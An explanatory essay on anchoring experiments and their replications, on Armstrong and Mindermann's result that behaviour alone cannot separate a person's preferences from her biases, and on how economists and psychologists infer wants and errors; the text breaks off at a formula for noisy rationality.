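# How people tell rational behaviour from bias, and why their judgements often agree

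## The puzzle and the terms needed to state it

People explain one another's behaviour partly by what someone wanted and partly by what went wrong. Most onlookers would say that a man who orders fish because he likes it got what he wanted, and that a man who orders it because he misread the menu made a mistake. This sorting is part of what philosophers call folk psychology, the everyday practice of explaining and predicting people's behaviour by their beliefs, wants and failings. Psychologists and economists do a more formal version of it when they call a pattern of choice a bias, meaning a systematic departure from rational choice. "Rational" here means choosing well given one's own wants and beliefs. Anchoring, for example, is a bias in which a recently heard, irrelevant number pulls a later estimate or price towards it.

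### The anchoring experiment

The best-known demonstration with prices is in Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec's *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003). At the first meeting of a market research course at MIT's Sloan School of Management, they showed 55 MBA students six products: a cordless trackball, a cordless keyboard, an average wine, a rare wine, a design book and a box of Belgian chocolates. The average retail price was about $70, but nobody mentioned prices. Each student turned the last two digits of her social security number into a dollar amount and said whether she would buy each product for that amount. Then she wrote down the most she would pay for each one.

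The students could have to spend real money based on their answers. A random device decided which of the two answers would count. If the second counted, the researchers drew a price at random, and the student bought at that price if it was no higher than her stated maximum. Her stated maximum determined whether she bought but not what she paid, so she had nothing to gain by misstating it.

Students whose digits fell above the median valued the products 57 to 107 per cent higher than the other students did. The top fifth of students by digits offered an average of $56 for the keyboard, and the bottom fifth offered $16. Across the six products, the correlation between digits and offers ranged from about 0.32 to 0.52. Yet the students ranked similar products in an orderly way, with more than 95 per cent valuing the keyboard above the trackball and the better wine above the ordinary one.

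Ariely and colleagues explain the combination with an imaginary student whose digits are 25. She has no exact price in mind for either wine, only a range, say $5 to $30 for the ordinary bottle and $10 to $50 for the rare one. Asked whether she would pay $25 for the ordinary bottle, she could answer either way and happens to say yes. To stay consistent, she must then value the ordinary bottle at $25 or more and the rare one higher still. Her later choices are consistent because she remembers the first, even though that choice was nearly arbitrary. An economist who saw only the consistency might wrongly conclude that she had settled preferences all along.

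Unfamiliarity with the goods does not seem to be the whole explanation. In a second experiment, Ariely and colleagues played an unpleasant high-pitched tone to 132 people, then asked some whether they would hear it again for 10 cents and others whether they would for 50 cents. The participants then named the lowest payment they would accept for listening to tones of various lengths. The first group asked for about 40 cents on average and the second for about 60, even though everyone had already heard the tone.

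### How large the effect is

Later researchers have had mixed results with these experiments. In *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012) had 79 students in a Los Angeles laboratory each generate a random number on a computer and then name selling prices for similar goods. The six correlations between number and price ranged from −0.108 to 0.207, and only one was statistically significant. When 78 students named buying prices, the correlations were all close to zero. The researchers found no anchoring for lotteries.

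The anchoring effect replicated somewhat better with the unpleasant tone. Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014), in *One Swallow Doesn’t Make a Summer*, played it to 116 students in Bologna and found that the higher anchor raised asking prices by about 29 per cent, compared with 50 per cent in the original study. The 29 per cent increase was too small to distinguish from chance in a sample of that size. Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson (2013), in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, objected to calling this a failure. Nearly half of the Bologna prices were 10 cents or less, where rounding can hide even a doubling, and the data were as compatible with a sizable effect as with none. The two sides disagree less than this exchange suggests, because Maniadis and colleagues also conclude that anchoring of prices is real and that its size is an open question.

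Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019), in *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, tried to find out why some earlier studies had found anchoring effects and others had not. They varied the source of the number (social security digits or a computer) and the setting (a class or a laboratory). They found strong effects, near the middle of the range of earlier results, but neither variation explained why the earlier results had differed so much. When they pooled their data with those of earlier studies, they found that the results depended on how far the range of the numbers overlapped with the range of prices people were willing to pay.

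There is far more evidence on anchoring in general, including in estimates of plain facts. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 effect sizes, finds a large average effect of 0.825 standard deviations, which remains large after correction for journals' tendency to publish positive results. But it also suggests that the effect is weaker or absent when the number is random and when participants have money at stake, and the social security experiment had both features. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, a preregistered study of 1,968 people, supports the first point but not the second. Numbers had less effect when they were less informative about the answer, but incentives made little or no difference.

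Concerns about data are another reason to rely on the independent work. Retraction Watch reports in *Procrastination study by Duke’s Dan Ariely retracted* that in September 2026 a journal retracted a 2002 paper on deadlines that Ariely co-wrote, after outside analysts reported signs of tampering in its data. It was his second retraction. Retraction Watch does not list the anchoring paper as retracted or under a formal expression of concern, but the original data for the tone experiment are lost, so nobody can recheck them.

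The safest reading is that an irrelevant number often shifts what people offer for a product, by an amount that varies between studies for reasons researchers have only partly identified. The figures from the MBA class are probably at the high end of the range. These differences matter little for the puzzle, which arises even if only one person's bid shifts with her digits.

### Why nobody calls it a preference

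Suppose a student with the digits 80 offers $50 for the keyboard, and would have offered $22 had her digits been 10. The usual description is that the number distorted her judgement. Another is that she likes to pay prices close to numbers she has just heard. On that description, she offered what she wanted to offer and made no mistake.

Hardly anyone takes the second description seriously, even though it fits the bids perfectly. Someone who rejects it would probably point out that people never report such a want, that shoppers do not look for low numbers before they buy or high ones before they spend a lot, and that a student who learned what had moved her bid would wish to change it. These are sensible replies, but they all rely on something besides the bids. The first holds only if people know what they want and report it truthfully. The second brings in more behaviour, which a stubborn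 defender can also fit by saying that the student likes to be near numbers she sees without looking for them. The third holds only if her later wish is a better guide to what she wants than her earlier bid was.

Ariely and colleagues assumed, rather than discovered, that the digits were irrelevant. They call anchors "normatively irrelevant" while still introducing the method, and then measure how far bids moved with the digits. A reader has to share their assumption that the bids ought not to have moved before the result looks like evidence of error.

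Another possible interpretation is that some students took the digits as a hint about the price, which would make them neither odd nor biased. In *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value*, the same researchers describe a social security number as essentially random, but Yoon and colleagues cite two earlier experiments in which 34 and 15 per cent of the participants considered their number informative. A student who raises her bid because she believes this is acting sensibly on a false belief. This interpretation is harder to apply to the tone, because a tone has no market price to guess.

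### Two accounts of one student

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann, who study how one might infer human preferences, supply a vocabulary for the disagreement between the first two descriptions. A *policy* is a full description of what a person would do in every situation. For the student and the keyboard, it is a rule that gives her bid *b* for every number *n* that her digits might have formed. An invented rule that fits the two bids above is

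*b* = 18 + 0.4*n*,

which gives $50 for 80 and $22 for 10.

A *reward function* describes what a person wants by giving numerical scores to outcomes or actions. A *planner* is whatever turns those wants into behaviour, including its skill, error and bias. A *planner-reward pair* splits a policy into a planner and a reward function that together produce it. The student's policy can be split in at least two ways.

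In the first pair the keyboard is worth $30 to her, and a bid scores worse the further it lies from $30:

*R*₁ = −(*b* − 30)².

The square is justified because, if every price from $0 to $100 is equally likely to come up in the buying procedure, her expected loss from misstating her maximum grows with the square of the misstatement. The planner *p*₁ finds the best bid, $30, and then moves 40 per cent of the way towards the last number heard. If the digits are 80, the gap is $50, so it moves $20 and ends at $50.

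The second pair has a more complicated want and a flawless planner. The student cares about the keyboard's worth and also about staying near the number:

*R*₂ = −0.6(*b* − 30)² − 0.4(*b* − *n*)².

The planner *p*₂ picks the bid with the highest score. The slope of *R*₂ is zero at that bid, so 0.6(*b* − 30) + 0.4(*b* − *n*) = 0, which gives the same rule as before, *b* = 18 + 0.4*n*. In the notation of Armstrong and Mindermann, *p*₁(*R*₁) = *p*₂(*R*₂), which means the two accounts predict the same bids from the student in every case, even though they describe completely different wants. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that the same kind of problem arises for any behaviour.

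*Bias* here means the way a planner departs from one that always chooses best. In the first pair it is the 40 per cent slide, and in the second pair there is none. Whether the $50 bid is biased therefore depends on which pair describes the student.

Nearly everyone favours the first pair because of a *normative assumption*, an assumption that cannot be derived from behaviour and that favours one planner-reward pair over another that predicts the same behaviour. Here the assumption might be that having just heard a number gives you no reason to pay more. Because observation cannot supply such assumptions, Armstrong concludes that they are part of the definition of what a person wants, rather than just a help in identifying a want that was already fixed.

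### Preference, bias and random error

Everyday language blurs these distinctions. "She paid too much for that keyboard" may mean that she likes keyboards more than the speaker does, that something pushed her bid up, or that her pen slipped. The first explanation concerns her preferences and belongs in the reward function, while the other two belong in the planner. If something pushed her bid up, that is a bias, which has a predictable direction, in this case predictable from her digits. A slip of the pen is random error, which has no pattern and would tend to cancel out over many bids.

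Repetition therefore helps an observer somewhat in identifying random error, if we set aside the suggestion that the bidder enjoys varying her bids, but it doesn't help distinguish preference from bias, because a liking for nearby numbers and an unintended pull towards them would both show up every time. The MBA class data also made it hard to separate the possible causes. The keyboard had the strongest correlation, about 0.52, so the digits account for roughly a quarter of the variation in students' offers for it. The rest reflects a mix of taste, income and noise, which can't be separated with only one offer per student.

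People use the word "bias" loosely. Armstrong has catalogued a range of things that people call by that name and found that they do not share a form. For example, a man choosing a mortgage compares only the first year's payments because he cannot work out all thirty years. His wants are in order and he chooses sensibly among the consequences he foresees, but he does not foresee enough of them. A woman who has resolved to stop smoking lights a cigarette after dinner, fully aware of what it does to her. Her calculation is sound. If anything has gone wrong, it is that she has given too much weight to a want for the next ten minutes and too little to a want for the next thirty years. An interviewer feels a flash of dislike at an applicant's accent and wishes that he did not. The dislike has the same form as any preference, since it ranks one applicant above another, so calling it a prejudice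 means refusing to count one of his own preferences.

Anchoring could go in more than one of these places. Armstrong treats it either as a flaw in a rule of thumb for estimating quantities or as a preference in its own right, and has argued that the second reading is possible.

The looseness matters because many definitions of what a person "really" wants start by removing biases. For example, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler equate preferences with the choices people would make given complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and no lack of self-control. If a bias is defined as whatever leads someone away from her preferences, the definition is circular. Someone has to say independently which departures count as biases, and for the interviewer's dislike that means saying which wants count as real preferences.

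### Armstrong's puzzle

Armstrong's puzzle has two parts. The first is how people make these judgements constantly and without apparent effort if behaviour is compatible with any set of wants. They must be adding normative assumptions, but it is far from obvious which ones, or how they came by them. The second is why observers often seem to agree, since they would split the same behaviour in very different ways if they added their assumptions at random. Armstrong also remarks that the judgements often seem to predict what people will do. This is a separate matter, because two planner-reward pairs with the same policy predict equally well.

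His example of agreement is anchoring. He says almost everyone agrees that it is a bias and almost nobody argues that it is a human value, but he cites no survey, and the experiments described above did not ask participants what they thought of their own bids. The literature offers a little support. Fudenberg and colleagues, who could barely find the effect, call the anchoring questions irrelevant, as Ariely's team does, and Maniadis's and Yoon's teams write similarly. These researchers disagree about whether the digits move people's bids, but they agree that the digits shouldn't. However, they are a dozen or so specialists in experimental economics and marketing, trained on much the same theory of choice, so their agreement may reflect that training more than what people in general think.

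## Why behaviour alone cannot separate a preference from a bias

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that no record of behaviour, however long, can separate a preference from a bias. If they are right, watching the student for longer would not show whether her digits biased her bid for the keyboard or she simply likes prices near numbers she has just heard. They were writing about machines that learn what people want by watching them, but the argument applies equally to a human observer. They prove some of its steps, but another, on which a good deal depends, is only a conjecture.

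### Any want fits any behaviour

In their set-up, the observer knows a person's whole policy π, which picks one action *a* from a finite list in each situation, or state, *s*. He also knows how the world responds to each action, so he can already predict everything she will do and would learn nothing more by watching her. He does not know her reward function *R*, whose scores run from −1 to 1, or her planner *p*, which turns any possible reward function, not just hers, into a policy. A planner-reward pair is *compatible* with her behaviour if *p*(*R*) = π.

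The first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function *R*, there is a planner *p* such that *p*(*R*) = π. To prove it, let *p* be the planner that produces π whatever reward function it receives. With this planner, the student bids 18 + 0.4*n* whether she loves keyboards, hates them or cares only about sailing. The second half of the theorem is that if a planner can produce π, some reward function makes it do so, which is true by the definition of "can produce".

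An observer who reasons with probabilities runs into the same gap. To work out how likely her behaviour would be if she had a certain want, he has to add up over all the planners she might have:

P(π | *R*) = Σ P(π | *R*, *p*) P(*p*).

The last term is how plausible he thought each planner before he saw her do anything. He has to bring that with him.

Researchers already knew of milder ways that behaviour can fail to reveal a preference. Doubling every score in a reward function leaves the best choices unchanged, but this is harmless because the options keep their order. Several preferences can also recommend the same action in the circumstances observed. If the person always chooses perfectly, watching her in enough different circumstances will tell them apart. More observation doesn't help here, because the observer already knows what she does in every circumstance.

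The gap matters most to someone who wants to help her. Let *V* be a policy's expected total reward. For a given reward function, the *regret* of the helper's policy is the *V* of the best possible policy minus the *V* of his own. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem from Everitt and colleagues, which shows that whatever the helper does, some reward function makes his regret at least half as large as the worst regret possible. This is because, for any reward function *R* and its opposite −*R*, the helper's two regrets add up to the difference in *V* between the best and worst policies for *R*, so at least one of them is half that difference or more. Since every reward function fits her behaviour, he cannot rule out the one on which he does badly.

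### Three accounts that always fit

The planner in the proof can be paired with a reward function that is zero everywhere, which gives an account in which the student wants nothing and bids as she does for no reason. This *indifferent planner*, *p*<sub>π</sub>, produces π whatever reward function it receives, so *p*<sub>π</sub>(0) = π.

On another account, the student wants only to do what she does. Let *R*<sub>π</sub>(*s*, *a*) be 1 if *a* is the action that π prescribes in state *s*, and 0 otherwise. The *greedy planner* *p*<sub>g</sub> takes whichever action scores highest at that moment. Only the prescribed action scores 1, so *p*<sub>g</sub>(*R*<sub>π</sub>) = π. If her digits are 80, she earns a point for bidding $50 and nothing for bidding $49. On this account she is perfectly rational, as anyone would be.

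The last of the three is the negative of that pair. For any planner *p*, let −*p* be the planner that reverses the sign of every score and then proceeds as *p* would, so that −*p*(*R*) = *p*(−*R*). Then −*p*<sub>g</sub>(−*R*<sub>π</sub>) = *p*<sub>g</sub>(*R*<sub>π</sub>) = π. In this case, the student hates everything she does, and she does it because she always picks the worst option.

Reversing the signs works on sensible accounts too. If (*p*, *R*) is compatible with her behaviour, so is (−*p*, −*R*). Suppose she actually wants to bid $30, which is what the keyboard is worth to her, but the digits shift her bid away from that amount. In the reversed account, she wants to bid as far from $30 as she can and fails in a perfectly systematic way.

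### Whether the simplest account is the right one

These accounts are silly, and a natural response is to apply Occam's razor and prefer the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, *K*, which is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of it.

Take any compatible pair and the shortest program for it. Add one brief instruction, "run the planner on the reward function", and you have a program for the policy. A few more lines turn the policy into any of the three trivial pairs. *R*<sub>π</sub>, for instance, only has to check whether a given action is the one the policy prescribes. So for every compatible pair,

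*K*(trivial pair) ≤ *K*(*p*, *R*) + *c*,

where *c* is the length of the added instructions. Since this holds for the simplest compatible pair as well, each trivial pair lies within *c* of the minimum. The reversed account is also close to its original. Two minus signs convert (*p*, *R*) into (−*p*, −*R*) and two more convert it back, so their complexities differ by at most *c* in either direction.

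Armstrong and Mindermann prove both propositions, provided that the programming language can express the added instructions briefly. The propositions are weaker than the paper's title suggests, because an account can be close to the simplest without being the simplest. Suppose that the sensible pair took a million bits, that no compatible pair was shorter, and that each trivial pair took 100 bits more. The usual way to turn simplicity into probability is to halve a hypothesis's starting probability for each extra bit. The sensible pair would then be far more probable than any trivial pair, and both propositions would still be true.

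The conjecture is that any sensible pair is well above the minimum, which would rule out this happy outcome. "Sensible" means consistent with human judgements about who is being rational. Armstrong and Mindermann do not try to prove the conjecture, because a proof would need a formal definition of "sensible", and that definition would probably already solve the problem. They instead offer three arguments for it.

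One argument is that a sensible account has to contain a lot of detail. It has to state how strongly irrelevant digits bias people's bids, for which person and which goods, and why the effect is larger for chocolates than for wine. But a person's behaviour contains that detail too, because her biases helped to produce it. The argument therefore shows that the sensible account is complicated, but not that anything simpler could generate the same behaviour.

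A better argument is that the sensible pair contains information that the behaviour lacks. From the pair one can calculate the person's regret in every state, which shows where she goes wrong and how badly. The trivial pairs contain almost no such information, because two of them imply no error anywhere and the other implies the same error at every step. People from different cultures, and even one person on different occasions, judge the same person's errors differently, which suggests that the behaviour doesn't determine what the errors are. If so, a program for the sensible pair has to specify the errors as well as the behaviour. But if the shortest program for her behaviour happened to work by running a planner on a set of wants, and these were the wants that people would credit her with, specifying the errors would add almost nothing to its length.

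Armstrong and Mindermann's remaining argument is that thinkers have looked for a simple method for inferring wants from behaviour for thousands of years and have not found one. They call this indicative rather than a proof.

A physicist divides the history of the world into laws and starting conditions. Physics also allows trivial divisions, such as an empty start followed by a "law" that lists everything that then happens. Few people think this defeats Occam's razor in physics, because they trust that the real laws are the shortest way of generating the history and that a trivial division could at best copy them and add a little. Wants and planners may not have the same standing in human behaviour as laws and starting conditions have in physics. Nobody has shown that the shortest description of a brain would divide into two parts, let alone where people draw the line between what someone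 wanted and what went wrong. The conjecture is therefore plausible, but it is partly a guess about brains.

The reversed account of the student is a problem even if the conjecture is false. Occam's razor might still favour the original account, but only slightly, because the reversed one adds just a couple of minus signs. In a physical theory, two cancelling minus signs are harmless because they leave the predictions unchanged. The reversed account also leaves the predictions unchanged, but a helper who adopts it will try to give the student the opposite of what she wants.

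### Four bids for chocolate

Rival accounts of the same behaviour can be plausible. *Toy model of preference, bias, and extra information* (Armstrong, 2021) describes a woman bidding for chocolate in a second-price auction, where the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. As in the MBA class, her best bid is what the goods are worth to her. The auctioneer calls milk chocolate "sweet" and dark chocolate "sour", and mentions a high or a low number at random before each sale.

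Suppose she values milk chocolate at £3 and dark at £1, and a high number raises each bid by £1 while a low number lowers it by £1. Her four bids are then £4, £2, £2 and £0. The table shows how two other explanations of her behaviour lead to the same bids.

| Chocolate and number heard | Values milk at £3 and dark at £1; the number biases her | Values milk at £3 and dark at £1; enjoys naming prices near the number | Values milk at £1 and dark at £3; the words and the number bias her |
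|---|---|---|---|
| Milk, high | 3 + 1 = £4 | 3 + 1 = £4 | 1 + 2 + 1 = £4 |
| Milk, low | 3 − 1 = £2 | 3 − 1 = £2 | 1 + 2 − 1 = £2 |
| Dark, high | 1 + 1 = £2 | 1 + 1 = £2 | 3 − 2 + 1 = £2 |
| Dark, low | 1 − 1 = £0 | 1 − 1 = £0 | 3 − 2 − 1 = £0 |

In the middle column, the pound reflects the pleasure she gets from being near the number. That pleasure is worth the change in her bid, so she makes no mistake. In the right-hand column, she prefers dark chocolate, but the word "sweet" adds £2 to what she would otherwise bid and "sour" takes £2 away.

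A friend buying her a present would want to know which account is true. He should buy milk if either of the first two is true, and dark if the last one is. Protecting her from stray numbers would help her if the first account is true, but would spoil her fun if the second is.

The words might also change how much she enjoys the chocolate, not just what she bids, just as a placebo can partly work on people who know it is a placebo. Armstrong combines the possibilities and counts six explanations that fit the same bids. Picking one of the six takes about 2.6 bits of information that the bids do not contain. This is what he means by saying that a person's preferences and biases carry more information than her behaviour.

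### Why further experiments need assumptions about people

Four bids show only a small part of a bidder's policy, and an experimenter could collect more, perhaps by letting the bidder choose the number herself. A bidder who enjoys naming prices near the number would pick the low number, because she could then enjoy herself and still bid low. A bidder who knew she had an anchoring bias would pick the amount she already meant to bid, which would cancel the bias. If she didn't know about it, she might pick at random.

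Suppose she picks at random. This is evidence against the simple account, that she enjoys nearby numbers. But a defender of that account can add that she also likes to answer at random when somebody asks her to choose a number. The expanded account fits all her behaviour so far.

It also sounds contrived. Armstrong replies that this is because of what the listener already believes about people: that they want money, that one pound is as good to them as another, that they pursue it fairly efficiently, and that they either think the announced number is irrelevant or know how to correct for it. He compares the illusion to the feeling that Thor is a simpler explanation than Maxwell's equations. Thor seems simple only because the listener already has a working model of persons.

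Another experiment might replace the word "sour" with "savoury". If bids for dark chocolate went up, most people would conclude that the wording had been distorting the bids, because they know that "sour" has unpleasant associations and "savoury" does not.

Armstrong thinks these assumptions are true, but he claims that observers bring them to the data rather than infer them from it. Experiments are useful because they eliminate accounts that predict the wrong choices. However, each new result is only one more piece of the bidder's policy, and the theorem applies to the whole policy, including what the bidder would do in experiments nobody has thought of yet.

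### How economists infer mistakes

Economists have traditionally treated people's choices as evidence of what is good for them, a method called revealed preference. If someone picks blueberries over huckleberries, they infer that she is better off with blueberries. In *Choices, situations, and happiness*, Kőszegi and Rabin (2008) argue that we can never tell from choices alone which situations make a person better off, even if we have unlimited data and the person is perfectly rational.

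They get there by a different route from Armstrong and Mindermann, who let the planner vary. Kőszegi and Rabin keep the planner perfect and let a person's wants depend on the menu she chooses from. Their example is deliberately extreme. Write *u*(cake | {cake, death}) for how well off a person is when she eats cake and could have had a painful death instead. Now suppose that

*u*(death | {death}) > *u*(cake | {cake, death}) > *u*(death | {cake, death}).

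A person might always choose cake over death, yet be happiest if death were her only option. Asking her to choose between a menu with both and a menu with only death would not reveal this preference. Being able to pick the menu with cake still gives her a way to avoid death, and she wants to have no way to avoid it.

Economists assume that an outcome is worth the same to a person whatever else she could have chosen, but no choice of hers could confirm this. The assumption is harmless in ordinary cases but doubtful in others. For example, someone who always shares when she gets the chance may love to give, or she may give out of guilt and wish the chance had never come up. Since she would share in both cases, her sharing can't show which is true.

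Kőszegi and Rabin (2008) argue in *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* that every theory needs assumptions of this kind, then ask how much a few modest ones can achieve. Their method starts with bets. If a person's liking for money does not depend on how a coin lands, an economist can infer her beliefs about the coin from her bets and compare them with the real odds. If the two differ, the economist looks for a theory of her wants and mistakes that also explains her behaviour elsewhere.

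They imagine two people, Fiona and Giles, choosing between gambles on a fair coin. Giles ranks a gamble that pays *x* on heads and *y* on tails by 0.5√*x* + 0.5√*y*, so each extra dollar matters a little less to him. Fiona does the same until she sees a run. After six heads she uses 0.45√*x* + 0.55√*y*, and after six tails she swaps the weights. Suppose one gamble pays $16 on heads and $25 on tails, and another pays $26 on heads and $16 on tails. Giles takes the second, which scores 4.55 against 4.50. After six heads Fiona takes the first, which now scores 4.55 against 4.49.

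The obvious reading is that Fiona believes tails is "due", a mistake known as the gambler's fallacy. Once an economist accepts this, he can identify what she wants as firmly as what Giles wants, and finds that they want the same thing. He can also infer her other tastes. If, after six heads, she asks for blueberries on tails and huckleberries on heads, he can infer that she prefers blueberries, because she asked for them on the outcome she thinks is more likely. An economist who insisted that Fiona just enjoys betting on tails after a run of heads could not infer which berry she prefers.

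Kőszegi and Rabin call that alternative "wacky", but they do not claim to have refuted it. In *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis* (2007), they point out that a model of perfectly rational people can reproduce any behaviour that a theory of mistakes explains, and can lead to either the same conclusions about welfare or the opposite ones. Their work is therefore compatible with the theorem. Armstrong and Mindermann would call the assumption that how much people value money does not depend on coin flips a normative assumption, and it is a very modest one given how much follows from it.

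The method has an advantage with coins because a fair coin has known odds to compare Fiona's beliefs with. No such figure exists for what a keyboard ought to be worth to a particular student.

Even when someone has clearly made a mistake, it may be uncertain what they wanted. Kőszegi and Rabin describe a pregnant woman who predicts that she will give birth without anaesthetics, and who would make that choice now if she could. During labour, she asks for them, so her prediction was wrong. Perhaps she could not imagine the pain beforehand, in which case the later choice serves her better. Or perhaps she truly wanted a birth without drugs but could not withstand the pain, in which case it would have been better to hold her to the earlier choice. Kőszegi and Rabin consider this a serious but ordinary scientific problem, and suggest looking for other behaviour that the two explanations predict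 differently. That is good advice if the candidate explanations are two recognisable human failings, but someone still has to decide that these are the ones to test.

### Objections to the result

The theorem that any preference is compatible with any behaviour is hard to dispute, because its proof is one line long. The step about simplicity is more open to objection.

*The choice of language.* The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Armstrong and Mindermann admit that their claim is false in some languages, such as one that abbreviates the sensible pair to "0" and gives every other pair an enormously long name. They therefore restrict the claim to languages that can express their few basic operations briefly, and what makes a language reasonable in general is a long-standing open question. This limits their result but gives little help to an observer, because to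 design a language that favours the sensible pair he would need to know that pair, or a good deal about how people judge one another, and so would be building his normative assumptions into the language.

*Running time.* The trivial pairs are short to write, but some are slow to run. To find the best action, the greedy planner has to consult the policy once for every possible action. Armstrong and Mindermann examine two measures that count running time as well as length, which might be expected to exclude the trivial pairs. Neither excludes the pair with the indifferent planner, which takes no longer to run than the policy. The other two pairs avoid exclusion only if a planner may read the program that computes the reward function, instead of just using its output, because it can then use a shortcut.

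Limiting the complexity of the planner still allows the greedy planner, which is about as simple as a planner can be, and limiting the complexity of the reward function still allows a reward of zero. Requiring the two to be equally complex would exclude all three trivial pairs. But one could still meet that requirement by treating the person as indifferent in some states and greedy in the rest, and adjusting the proportions until the complexities matched.

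Stricter assumptions about how people choose can make it possible to infer what they want from their behaviour. Many researchers assume noisy rationality, meaning that people choose better options more often but not always. This considerably narrows the range of preferences that could explain a person's choices, but it leads researchers to misread people who make systematic errors, because a repeated mistake looks like a preference. Any assumption strong enough to identify a single set of preferences is itself normative, and may be false.

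*Tests of agency.* Crediting people only with wants that they actually pursue would rule out some explanations of their behaviour, but not all. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) restates a test of this kind from MacDermott and colleagues, in which behaviour is directed at a goal to the extent that one can predict it well by assuming that it aims at that goal. A reward of zero fails the test because it makes every action equally good and so predicts none of them. Reversed wants also fail, because a person pursuing them would act differently. But a want to do exactly what one does passes, because it predicts the behaviour perfectly.

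To rule that one out too, the observer could require that the goal be much simpler than the behaviour that serves it, and that no simple policy serve it equally well. Winning at chess meets both requirements, because the goal is easy to state and good play is hard to produce. The goal "do exactly what I do" doesn't meet the first, because stating it takes as long as describing the behaviour.

This seems the most promising of the technical replies, since it removes all three trivial pairs and distinguishes a person's wants from their opposites by assuming that people are fairly good at getting what they want. The assumption is reasonable, but we could not have learned it from behaviour alone. The test is also too coarse to show whether anchoring is a bias or a preference, because a taste for keyboards is easy to state, and so is a taste for keyboards combined with a taste for nearby numbers.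 Good prediction is also not quite the aim. In *preferences as an instinctive stance*, Armstrong distinguishes modelling people to predict them from modelling them to find out what they want.

Asking people what they prefer does not avoid the theorem, because what they say is also behaviour. If the student says that she wishes the digits had not affected her, that statement is part of her policy, and the indifferent planner produces it as readily as it produced her bid. Taking her word for it therefore also requires an assumption.

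Kőszegi and Rabin would like economists to use happiness surveys, smiles and brain scans alongside choices. Such evidence can separate cases that choices cannot, such as the person who loves to share and the one who gives out of guilt. But someone has to interpret it, for example by deciding whether a smile shows a satisfied want or politeness. A brain scan measures more than behaviour, so it could distinguish two people who behaved identically, but it would not show which activity was the wanting and which was the mistake.

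## How observers infer wants and errors from what people do

To infer what people want from what they do, an observer has to assume something about how wants lead to actions. Observers usually start by assuming that people act sensibly, given what they want and believe. Someone who sees a neighbour leave with an umbrella supposes that she wants to stay dry and expects rain. Observers drop this assumption when they see signs that a person is misinformed, tempted, acting out of habit or not thinking far enough ahead. Philosophers have argued about whether anyone could do without the assumption. Psychologists have tested when people rely on it, mostly by showing them short stories or animated figures.

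### Why interpreters start by assuming good sense

The philosopher Donald Davidson thought that we can't understand other people without assuming they are right about most things. *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974) gives the example of a friend who sees a ketch sail past and admires the handsome "yawl", another two-masted boat that is easily confused with a ketch. The friend may have mistaken the boat, or he may have seen it correctly and use the word "yawl" for what other people call a ketch. If the boat is close and his eyesight is good, the second explanation is more likely.

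An interpreter who knows neither what a speaker's words mean nor what he believes has this problem with every sentence. She has to assume something, and Davidson had her assume that the speaker is mostly right and consistent by her own standards. This is the *principle of charity*. Davidson argued that if we interpreted someone as wrong about nearly everything, we would no longer have a reason to think that he was saying anything. He did not offer the principle as a kindness or as a finding about how sensible people are. It allows for many mistakes, as long as the speaker is mostly sensible, but the interpreter cannot use it to identify which remarks are mistaken.

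Daniel Dennett based a method of prediction on a similar idea and called it the *intentional stance*. As he describes it in *The Intentional Stance* (1987), an observer treats a thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs and wants. Someone playing against a chess computer does this when she ignores its circuits and asks which move would be best for it.

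Assuming that people are sensible works less well for interpreting their errors. In *Making Sense of Ourselves* (1981), Dennett describes a boy selling lemonade at 12 cents a glass, who takes a quarter and hands back 11 cents instead of 13. The boy has made a mistake, but it is hard to say what he believes. He might think that 12 from 25 leaves 11, that the price is 14 cents, or that the two coins in his hand come to 13. Dennett doubted that there has to be a right answer, because we ascribe beliefs by assuming good sense, and the boy's mistake breaks that assumption. Stephen Stich objected that people easily predict one another's mistakes, which would be odd if they expected ideal reasoning. He thought that people expect others to resemble themselves, an idea close to what psychologists call simulation.

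Even infants seem to assume that others act sensibly. In *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*, György Gergely, Gergely Csibra and colleagues (1995) showed infants an animation in which a small circle jumped over a barrier to reach a large circle. They repeated it until the infants lost interest, then removed the barier and showed the small circle either making the same jump or going straight across. Infants tend to look longer at what surprises them, and these infants looked longer at the jump, even though they had seen it many times and had never seen the straight path. Other infants had first watched the circle make the same jump while the barrier stood out of its way, so the jump had never served a purpose. They did not look longer at either ending.

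In *Teleological reasoning in infancy* (2003), Gergely and Csibra explained such results by saying that infants connect an action, a goal and the physical obstacles, and can work out any one of these from the other two. On this account, infants do not need to consider what the circle believes. *An evaluation of neurocognitive models of theory of mind* says that adults also use this kind of reasoning, which it calls teleology, when they predict that someone will do whatever the circumstances require.

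In a later experiment, reported in *Rational imitation in preverbal infants* (Gergely, Bekkering and Király, 2002), 14-month-olds watched an adult switch on a lamp by touching it with her forehead. When her hands were free, 69 per cent of the infants later used their own foreheads, compared with 21 per cent when she had been holding a blanket around herself. Gergely and colleagues concluded that the infants saw her use of her forehead as deliberate only if she could have used her hands. Markus Paulus and colleagues later proposed another explanation that also fits the results. When the adult's hands were free, she rested them on the table, as infants have to do to lean forward, so her movement was easier for them to copy.

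### Working backwards from an action

Ho and Griffiths (2021), in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, distinguish two kinds of model. A forward model starts from what a person wants and believes and predicts what she will do. An inverse model runs the other way, from her action to her wants and beliefs. *Inverse planning* builds the second out of the first by using Bayes' rule:

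P(*w*, *b* | *a*) ∝ P(*a* | *w*, *b*) × P(*w*, *b*).

Here *w* is a set of wants, *b* a set of beliefs and *a* the action. The middle term is how likely someone with those wants and beliefs is to take that action. The last term is how likely the observer thought those wants and beliefs were before seeing the action. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so the observer multiplies the two terms for each combination of wants and beliefs, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

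The middle term needs a forward model, and most researchers use noisy rationality:

P(*a*) = exp(*βU*(*a*)) / Σ exp(*βU*(*a*′)).

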